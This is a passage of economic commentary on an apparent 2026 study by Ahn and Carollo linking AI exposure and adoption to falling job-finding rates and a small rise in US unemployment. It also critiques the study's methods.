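Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combine measures of AI exposure and adoption in the United States up to mid-2026. They give each worker in the Current Population Survey an exposure score for their occupation and an adoption score based on how often job advertisements ask for AI skills. Since the arrival of language models, job-finding rates have fallen most among workers who score high on both, while differences between groups in rates of job loss have changed little. They control for industry and labor market tightness (the number of vacancies relative to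 job seekers) when estimating AI's effect on workers' chances of being hired. They estimate that AI has raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, though this figure is considerably uncertain.

Controlling for labor market tightness removes some of the business cycle's effect, but it may also remove some of AI's effect, because AI can reduce vacancies. Ahn and Carollo measure adoption by industry, not by employer, so a bank that hasn't adopted AI gets the same score as its competitors. This captures spillovers and early hiring freezes that a comparison between banks would miss, but it reintroduces confounding from shocks that hit whole industries. They report recent signs of recovery in job finding among the most affected workers, which would fit a cyclical slowdown better than a growing effect of AI.

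A sharper test would measure the US payroll gap separately for employers that use AI and those that do not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot do this with their current data because the firms are anonymous and cannot be matched to outside data on AI adoption.
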